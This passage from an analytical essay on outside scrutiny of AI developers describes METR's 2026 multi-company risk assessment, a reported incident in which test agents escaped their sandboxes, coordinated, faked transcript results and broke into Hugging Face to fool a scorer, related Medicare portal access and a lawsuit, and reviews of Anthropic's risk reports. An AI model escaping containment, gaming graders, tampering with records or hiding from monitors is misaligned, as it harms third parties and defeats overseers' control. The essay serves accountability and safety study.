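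Secrecy would remain a problem even with a clear legal exemption. A developer that let a competitor's researchers examine an unreleased model, its training data or its raw reasoning would give away some of what makes the model valuable. The results can also be sensitive, since a detailed description of a successful jailbreak shows others how to repeat it. Six large developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share some safety information with each other. Felstead notes that the public has been told very little about how this works. Such sharing may well make the models safer, but it doesn't help outsiders judge them.

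### Who was missing

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had set a broader goal at the start, close to what joint fact-finding requires. Its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) said that assessments should involve many kinds of stakeholders, including people whom the systems might directly affect, both in the approach and in interpreting the results.

Officials and researchers seem to have framed all the questions. The US institute's outside help in testing o1 came from the National Security Agency and other federal bodies. Civil society groups attended the network's meeting in Seoul, but the three exercises were over by then. OpenAI and Anthropic used tests that their own staff had chosen. None of the published accounts mentions an affected person or group helping to decide what to test.

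The institutes' native speakers came closest to providing local knowledge. They spotted literal translations that made no sense in their culture, and noticed that models refused requests less bluntly in languages where a direct refusal would be rude. Kenya's institute also wrote ten fraud tasks, and the tools used in them, for the third exercise. Fraud victims or bank staff could also have suggested tasks, without needing access to the models' internals, and helped decide which ambiguous cases should count as failures.

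## One assessment of four developers by METR

OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's public models. In early 2026 both companies, along with Google and Meta, let METR examine their most capable in-house models. METR is an outside non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. The forecasters who disagreed about AI risk had already picked a question about a future METR finding as the one most likely to bring their views closer together. METR published its assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on 19 May. It went further than the government institutes' tests in 2024 because METR also asked how the companies used and supervised AI internally.

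### From the agreements to the public report

METR chose the subject before the pilot began. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to assess whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk from loss of control. METR would assess each company separately and combine the results into a public report on the industry. The plan grew out of METR's earlier work on single models, particularly an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025.

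The pilot had seven stages:

1. Agreements. Each company agreed terms with METR. A company could redact its own non-public information, but it had no right to approve the public report.
2. Models. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March.
3. Confidential information. Each company told METR about its models' capabilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its progress was.
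4. Private reports. METR wrote a separate report for each company.
5. Approval of facts. Each company decided which pieces of its non-public information METR could disclose.
6. Courtesy draft. METR sent the companies a near-final version a week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments, but it was giving notice and not asking for permission.
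7. Publication. METR published the industry-wide report, which no company could veto.

METR thanks company staff for helping to work out this process, which had no established template. So the companies had some influence over how METR investigated, though apparently not over what it investigated.

METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as working out how to mimic sunlight, to judge what the agents could do. It also collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or knowingly gone beyond what a user wanted, to judge whether they might attempt something harmful. These incidents came from published documents, METR's own tests and private reports from the companies, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes all three kinds in a public chart. Outsiders have therefore learned of at least some incidents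 that only a developer would otherwise have known about.

METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or to benchmarks meant to measure a model's tendencies. The sceptical forecasters, who wanted to see real systems behave dangerously, would probably approve. METR gave some weight to noteworthy absences of evidence, a choice that is harder for outsiders to assess. The absence of a certain kind of incident is reassuring only if METR would have heard about one, and that depended partly on a company noticing it and choosing to report it. In joint fact-finding, the parties would have argued about how much weight each kind of evidence should get before seeing any results.

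METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

Someone worried about AI could quote the first half of this finding, and a sceptic could quote the second. The finding doesn't settle the forecasters' question either, because they asked whether models could evade deactivation "in the wild", while METR assessed agents inside the companies that built them.

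### Why METR assessed companies and not models

The US and UK institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 shortly before release. Testing then makes sense for risks that begin when the public gets a model, such as customers using it to commit crimes. But loss of control could begin earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, so a test just before release could come too late. A developer might use a model on its own code for months before releasing it, or never release it.

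Testing the model also covers only part of the risk. Whether an agent could start a rogue deployment depends on which of the company's systems it can reach and how closely people there supervise it, so two companies could run the same model and face quite different risks.

Periodic assessments also spare the evaluator from having to fit the work between a model's completion and its launch. METR considers this approach much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at its public release. It also says that the breadth and depth of the pilot allowed it to put a bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR made these claims in an update for its supporters, whose donations pay for the work, so they are not a neutral judgement. But the basic argument for assessing companies rather than single models still seems sound.

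One drawback of this approach is that its findings age quickly. METR published nine weeks after the assessment window closed, by which time the companies may have been using better models. METR also expected that within months rogue deployments would become substantially harder to stop.

The other drawback is that a periodic assessment may not be connected to any decision. If an evaluator finds a serious problem just before a release, the developer can delay the release. In METR's pilot, the four companies only received a report, and METR's summary doesn't mention any commitment by them to act on bad findings or even reply to them. Karl and colleagues would have wanted a written promise from whoever had the power to decide, and the Guadalupe River collaborative had a flood-control plan to choose at the end.

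### Leaving without a trace

METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and describes the reasons. The most important is probably that a company could leave silently, without giving a reason, at any point until it approved some of its non-public information for the report.

The companies received their private reports before they approved any facts, so a company could have let METR study its models, read what METR had written about it, and then left. Readers would have seen a report on three companies without knowing that a fourth had taken part. For the same reason, they could infer little from any other developer's absence.

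Harvard and the American Cancer Society could not back out as quietly, because they had signed a memorandum. A company that leaves the World Bank ombudsman's process still faces the complaint. METR could have created some milder pressure to stay by announcing the participants at the start, since people would then have noticed if one left.

METR says it offered companies the option to leave because its work relies on good relationships with them. Some might have refused to join without it. An assessment of four companies that could have left is more informative than no assessment, and METR told readers about the option so they could take it into account. But the worse METR's findings about a company were, the more the option would have protected it.

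### What METR left out

Each company could veto facts in the report, though not the report itself, and vetoing facts could still weaken it. For example, if METR judged a risk to be low because of a particular safeguard, and the company would not let METR mention that safeguard, METR could still publish its conclusion, but readers would have to take it on trust.

METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It states that the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions, except where noted in the report. However, it also says that the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims, and that it did not flag all of these. A reader who weighs the evidence differently from METR might have found one of the unflagged details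 important, but can't check without knowing what the details were or where they would have appeared.

A company could also ask METR to include a fact without naming the company. This does little harm to an assessment of the whole industry, because a serious problem at one of four leading developers is a serious problem for the industry. But a regulator would need to know which company to call, and the other three would also come under suspicion.

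METR left some things out on its own initiative. It had a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". A careful editor might cut such a claim, but METR doesn't mention being as strict with weak claims that flattered a company. If it was stricter with criticism, the report could make the companies look somewhat better than the evidence did, even though every sentence in it is true.

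METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. One argument for this is that METR did not have equally detailed evidence about all four, since it could also draw on a separate exercise that one of its researchers had carried out inside Anthropic. In a ranking, a company that let METR see more might have looked worse simply because METR had more to find, which would give the others a reason to show less next time. But a company has less reason to improve if it knows nobody will compare it with its rivals, and customers, investors and regulators would find a comparison useful.

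Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, has since argued for a stricter standard than the pilot met. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes in a personal capacity that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their scientific judgement. They should be able to read the evidence and form their own views. She gives three reasons:

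- Companies would learn from each other. They find it hard to share details privately with competitors, for social and legal reasons, so they mostly learn from what others publish.
- Scientists outside the companies could join the discussion about safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from fast progress.
- People could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only its overall verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated properly, and a company could get away with hiring a friendly one.

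The pilot did only moderately well by this standard. METR published its reasoning and much of its evidence, but readers still had to trust its judgement about which redactions mattered. Cotra accepts that evaluators can never publish everything, because they have limited time and companies have intellectual property to protect.

She also questions whether outsiders should concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims. She thinks these claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and that new evidence about the risk is needed more. Joint fact-finding is based on a similar idea, since the parties start with open questions rather than one side's finished argument. METR's pilot fits that description better than a review of a company's own report would, because METR began with its own question and gathered evidence on it.

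### Does the evaluator need the company more?

An unnamed reader of METR's summary thought its list of limits might be the most important part. The reader also thought an evaluator can't insist on much when companies take part voluntarily, because it needs their goodwill more than they need its verdict.

METR anticipates this sort of criticism and stands by its claims and conclusions despite the limits. It points out that earlier arrangements required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. It also agrees with part of the criticism, since it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

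METR's main problem is access, not money. Donors fund it, and METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept a significant amount of free use of the companies' models for its research. Its funding still leaves it better placed than the Guadalupe facilitators, who took payment from one side. But donors cannot give it access to companies' models. It has evaluated Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 without any involvement from their developers, but only because they were publicly available, so nobody can assess a company's unreleased models that way.

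The companies also benefit from working with METR. By October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, AI companies were presenting outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. That argument works only if people believe the evaluators, and there are few of them. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. A company that wants a credible assessment might therefore accept terms it would once have refused.

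But the companies still choose their evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence. A company that finds METR too demanding can look for another evaluator or use none. The anonymous reader was probably right about the balance of power in early 2026, and METR's account of its own choices is the best evidence for that. However, the balance depends on how much the public and governments expect developers to submit to outside checks, and a legal requirement could change it quickly.

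### Regulators, lawmakers and everyone else

The pilot differs most from joint fact-finding in that only METR and the companies took part. METR chose to examine loss of control, the risk it exists to study. A bank might have asked about fraud, and a hospital about what would happen if a model it relied on failed. METR's summary mentions no role for regulators or affected people in choosing the questions or interpreting the answers. Business Standard quotes METR's president, Chris Painter, as saying that METR is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", but the public had no way to hold it to account during the pilot.

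The UK's AI Security Institute is among METR's donors, and METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. Either body could have represented the public to some extent, but the summary doesn't mention either as a participant.

METR designed the study, so it was involved earlier than an auditor who checks a finished claim, but the companies had already built the models and put them to use. Everyone else became involved on 19 May. Lawmakers could question METR after that, and Painter addressed a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*), but the senators could no longer influence what METR had asked the companies in February.

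Very few people saw the underlying evidence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may see information about non-public models, and they refer to the models by codename. So most of METR's own staff may have had to rely on what their colleagues could tell them. These precautions are similar to the secure computing facility that protected the air pollution data, and they probably made the companies more willing to share. They also mean a second group of experts could not check METR's work from the original material without asking the companies again.

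All four companies stayed to the end and allowed METR to publish some of their private information, which suggests that they found the process tolerable, but it is hard to tell whether they accepted the findings. METR wrote the conclusions alone. In joint fact-finding, the parties would have tried to interpret the results together and recorded where they disagreed.

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the campaign group Secure AI Now, recommends the pilot as a guide to what the US Congress should require, and praises the companies' lack of approval rights over the final report. The companies had no approval rights over the report as a whole, but they could remove individual facts and leave without anyone knowing. A law that copied the pilot exactly would give companies the same powers.

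### Waiting for a second round

In May METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. It does not seem to have published another assessment of several companies by 20 November. The newest entry in a list of risk assessments on METR's home page dates from 22 September, and the only Frontier Risk Report in the list is the first one. Three publications from October and November covered either Anthropic alone or models that the public can use.

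Two of them concern Anthropic. The smaller is a review of one section of the company's report on its risks, published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but that the company made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. METR had therefore not made the pilot's ban on vetoes a minimum condition for working with a company. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future, because they had started this review before Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access in October.

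The larger one is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This time METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know more about what is missing than they did in May, but much more of the key evidence is missing.

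The terms of a second industry-wide round are not yet publicly known, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would each have to agree to them. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared publication would reveal trade secrets, but that Anthropic had since become more open in its negotiations.

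METR would also have trouble comparing a second round with the first. The government institutes found that changing the prompt or scoring rule could move a model's score by several points, so METR would ideally repeat the tests it used in February and March. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure. The old tests may be too easy for the new models, but if METR replaces them, readers may not be able to tell how much of any change in the results comes from the models.

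## The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In May 2026, METR warned that AI agents inside a developer could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Two months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs an online platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR to help work out why, which gave METR a specific event to explain. Hugging Face also had its own records.

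The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into software through a given flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access, but the agents found ways to message each other and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, without instructions from any person to do so, they broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and took credentials, private code and some data connected with such tests.

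### Two companies investigate the same break-in

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

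OpenAI's technical report describes what happened next. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day.

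OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI made some fixes and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were inside Hugging Face within days. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the agents were communicating on this scale.

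Readers know about these warnings because OpenAI published them on 26 August. That counts in the company's favour, but nobody outside it was responsible for checking whether the list was complete.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an outside analysis, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July, METR had proposed that AI companies should log their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally through independent researchers, as The Decoder reports. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day.

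The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood, who was under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work in unusual detail. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

OpenAI originally planned for them to spend two days in its offices. After each of their first two reports pointed out gaps or unclear points in the data, it invited them back, for a total of six days. This greatly improved the evidence. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had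 used the main message board.

The team could then check how much was missing. They picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. With only the first batch, readers would have had to trust OpenAI's choice of which agents to show.

The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, and the team interviewed nine researchers. But the team could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. It also could not run the internal research model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

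Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the team had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent in the transcripts had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and the AI summary of the episode did not make clear how deceptive this was. Wijk and colleagues found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they say they might not have noticed if it had.

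The attackers had also interfered with the records. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, where an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The fakes the team found were small, obvious experiments. Subtler ones would have been harder to find, although the team saw no sign of any. The auditors of the air pollution studies had to deal with lost paperwork, but not with this kind of tampering.

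### What OpenAI could keep out

OpenAI had a say in both the questions and the text. The agreement listed seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the other, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

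The agreement excluded several questions that an injured party would probably ask:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were good enough.

It also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. These dates excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who wrote an account based on the reports, thought this second break-in seemed even more concerning.

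Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The team's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 such quotations, citing its intellectual property, so the team paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They stated that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to their conclusions, except those they noted in the report.

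OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the team made some changes in response. The companies' comments had less effect on METR's assessment of four developers. Wijk and colleagues admit they worried that a harsh experience would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that they took this into account in some decisions about the text. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't see what a team without that worry would have written, which is a drawback of depending on invitations.

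### Comparing the accounts

Hugging Face, OpenAI and the METR and Redwood team each published an account. Hugging Face published its own reconstruction in late July, and Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes part of it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises its findings on motive and damage. The main points compare like this:

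| | Hugging Face | OpenAI, August report | METR and Redwood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | About 17,600 recovered actions | No number of agents, but code run on 41 Hugging Face server processes | About 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of them in the attack |
| Models | Unknown at first | Mostly an internal research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95% the internal model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
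| Motive | To find test material and solutions | To solve the test | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked and fool it |
| Causes | Two flaws in its own data-processing software | Unknown software flaws, unexpected coordination and weak controls | Impossible tasks, a shared message board and many agents running for days |

The figures on scale count different things, so they do not conflict. Hugging Face could see what happened on its servers but not how many agents were responsible. OpenAI could have counted the agents but did not do so in its report. It did tell reporters that METR's figure was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

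The accounts differ more on motive. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers days before the attack, within hours of setting up their main message board. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any that had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about getting past this check. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

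Nobody could have learned the agents' motive from Hugging Face's logs, because it depends on what the agents were thinking. The motive also affects the remedy. A developer can guard the answers better if agents want them, but removing impossible tasks would probably help more if agents are trying to fool the grader on a task they can't complete. Both motives played some part, since a summary by Greenblatt (2026) lists the search for particular solutions among the agents' other reasons. Whichever motive mattered more, hundreds of agents joined the attack knowing it was outside their task.

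The cause of the breach is the least settled part of the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues report that 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs may be impossible to break into in the intended way. An agent given an impossible task had a strong incentive to look for a way to cheat. This is a useful answer to the question OpenAI had asked them to add, but it directs attention to the test rather than to the model or the people supervising it.

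According to OpenAI's report, the company had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some of that training took place while agents were already using an unauthorised message board. This could be the more important cause, because the model might take the same habits into a different test. But training was outside the METR and Redwood team's scope, and OpenAI redacted some of what the team had learned about it. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of the cause that may matter most for future models.

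The two reports also could not serve as full checks on each other. OpenAI used the team's findings in its report, but the team did not see that report before publication and had agreed not to assess its claims.

### What Hugging Face could check

Hugging Face had more evidence than most injured parties. It detected the attack, recovered some of the agents' logs from outside its own systems, and matched them with its records. It did this before it knew who was responsible, so its basic account of the damage did not depend on OpenAI's goodwill. It reported that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests.

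Hugging Face's records helped OpenAI connect the two incidents, and OpenAI then contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction. Wijk and colleagues also used Hugging Face's published timeline to support their finding that the agents lost access on 13 July. This is fairly close to the later stages of joint fact-finding, in which parties with different evidence compare it.

Hugging Face seems to have had no part in the earlier stages. METR and Redwood agreed on the seven questions with OpenAI, and their report doesn't mention asking Hugging Face what it wanted to know or letting it comment on a draft. Hugging Face might well have asked why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service, but that question was out of scope because it concerns safeguards.

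Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In a statement that OpenAI published, he also thanked the company for its collaboration. His remarks suggest that he accepted the basic account, but he made them on 21 July, five weeks before the full reports. Hugging Face also had practical reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which had just given it special access to its models for cybersecurity work.

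Other affected people had much less chance to check anything. The agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users and to customers of other services. Most of these people had no security team and could learn what had happened to their accounts only if a company told them.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, but the Australian government learned of a separate incident from OpenAI. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

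Those 12 weeks include two delays. For at least the first six, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. This was a failure of monitoring, but a company can't report something it hasn't found. OpenAI then waited between 10 days and nearly six weeks before reporting it, depending on when in August it found out. The second delay probably does more harm to trust, because OpenAI chose to wait.

OpenAI was searching through a huge volume of agent activity, and a false alarm about a health system could frighten people needlessly. These are reasons to wait, but a company can warn an affected party privately and say that the details are uncertain. Hugging Face went further by telling the public about its own breach before it knew who was responsible or whether the agent had reached customers' data.

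On 28 July OpenAI said it was finding a few cases of agents using other people's accounts and would keep notifying the owners of those services directly. It also said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Both statements may have been accurate at the time. After September, though, readers had reason to take the second as covering only what OpenAI had found so far. The owner of another system who had heard nothing from OpenAI could not tell whether the agents had left that system alone, OpenAI had not yet discovered that they hadn't, or OpenAI knew and had not yet told the owner.

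Late notice also kept the Australian government out of the fact-finding. It could not search its own records while they were recent, and some organisations delete logs after a few weeks. Nor could it propose a question for METR and Redwood to investigate, because they had agreed their scope with OpenAI in July and published in August. By the hearing, members of parliament could ask OpenAI to explain itself but could not influence what the investigations covered.

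Nobody seems to have measured whether the delay reduced Australians' trust in OpenAI. Research on fair procedures suggests it would, since people who cannot check a claim tend to judge it by how the other side has treated them. However, the agents' access to the portal could have damaged trust even if OpenAI had reported it the same day. The Hugging Face case can't separate the two effects, because Hugging Face's chief executive runs an AI company and may have been more forgiving than a patient would be.

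### An inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic had reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR's account in The Decoder. Anthropic also agreed to an inquiry by METR. METR does not appear to have published the result of that inquiry by 20 November, and its October publications about Anthropic covered other subjects.

This may only mean that the work takes time. The OpenAI team published four weeks after its agreement, but it answered a narrow set of questions about a few days of activity. Anthropic's agreement to an inquiry is public, so people can at least notice if no report ever appears. That is an improvement on METR's first assessment of four developers, which a company could have left without anyone knowing it had taken part.

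### California's allegations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). His office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper safety procedures and misled the public about it. It claims that this conduct broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and made OpenAI a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

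According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The article adds that OpenAI reported the more than 80 incidents itself and that nobody has separately confirmed them as cyberattacks. It also reports an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

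OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it, for example by publishing technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In October he had said that OpenAI had notified the affected organisations. No court has ruled on any of the claims. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation the state can prove.

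The independent report only partly addresses the lawsuit. It supports OpenAI's claim that it let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. But California's central allegation is that the safeguards were inadequate, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess them. Their report is therefore not a general verdict on OpenAI's conduct.

If the allegation about the 80 incidents is true, the lawsuit has already revealed something that the voluntary inquiry could not. An attorney general does not need an invitation and has no reason to protect a working relationship. But he wants to win, and OpenAI now has a strong legal reason to be careful about what it says. Bonta also relies partly on what OpenAI chose to publish, such as its October report that agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude that disclosure is risky, or equally that withholding incidents is worse, since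 Bonta treats the gap between 27 and 80 as part of the offence.

### Before the decision and after the harm

People consulted before a decision can influence it, and the evidence on early consultation suggests that this makes them feel more fairly treated. OpenAI decided alone to run ExploitGym with reduced safeguards and to restart it in July. Hugging Face and others who bore some of the risk had no chance to influence those decisions, and a later inquiry could not give them one.

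But an inquiry after harm can produce much better evidence. Unlike the participants in the European code of practice, the METR and Redwood team got about 1,300 transcripts about a particular event. They learned, for example, that agents had broken into a company to get past a check that did not exist, which nobody would have thought to raise at a consultation. Public attention probably made OpenAI more willing to share, as pressure from Congress and industry had moved Harvard to offer its data.

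The affected people are also easier to identify after an incident, and they may have their own evidence. But everyone then has something to lose. The developer faces lawsuits, the victim may want compensation or a continuing partnership, and the evaluator hopes to be invited back. Before an incident, a developer and its critics can discuss what a fair investigation would involve without knowing who it will embarrass.

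Developers could therefore consult people about the terms of an inquiry before they need one. They could agree on how soon to warn an affected party, who may propose questions, which records investigators will get, and what the company may redact. METR's July proposal covered some of this, but it came after the attack, and the agreement with OpenAI followed a day later. The terms would also need to allow participants nobody can name in advance, since probably no one at OpenAI would have thought in May to invite Hugging Face or Medicare.

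## Outside checks on Anthropic's account of its own risks

OpenAI and METR agreed the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry only after the attack. The year before, Anthropic had started letting METR check its claims about risk. The company publishes risk reports explaining how much risk it thinks its models pose and why, and METR reviews some of them. The first three reviews came out on 28 October 2025, 12 March 2026 and 8 May 2026, according to METR's *Featured Research*. On 5 November 2026, METR published a more ambitious study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up.

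The reviews resemble peer review, because Anthropic has already written its argument when METR starts work. The study was somewhat closer to joint fact-finding, because METR began with an open question and Anthropic's researchers helped it collect the evidence. As far as the published accounts show, no regulator, rival or affected person took part in either.

### How a review works

The reviews of October 2025 and March 2026 covered reports on sabotage, which here means serious harm that a model causes by acting against the wishes of the people running it. For the March review, Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages withheld from the public version. METR sent more than two dozen questions about specific parts, and Anthropic answered them. METR then published two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 11 February and one of a revised version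 that Anthropic sent on 3 March.

METR recommends that readers use the first. Publishing both helps, because someone who saw only the corrected report couldn't tell what was wrong with the original.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its main disagreement was about the tests Anthropic had used to look for bad behaviour. METR thought that Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of them as tests and behaved better as a result. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they could have missed more. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

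### Sixteen answers to a survey

The May review, which examined a section on automated research in another Anthropic report, shows in more detail what this procedure can find. The worry is that an AI system that can do research by itself could speed up the development of AI, or of something like a biological weapon, so much that safety measures could not keep up.

As METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains, Anthropic's case went roughly like this:

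1. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. Therefore it can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early warning for other fields.
4. Therefore the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field is very low.

METR thought this argument had a gap even if the first step was right. AI could make research dangerously fast without automating all of it, for example if AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction. METR also wanted an argument for the third step, because Anthropic had not shown that AI research would become risky before research in biology or cybersecurity.

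The evidence for the first step was weak too. Opus 4.6 was too good for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, which is not a very low risk, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

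Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers suggested less risk. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but thought employees might find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

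### What METR saw and what changed

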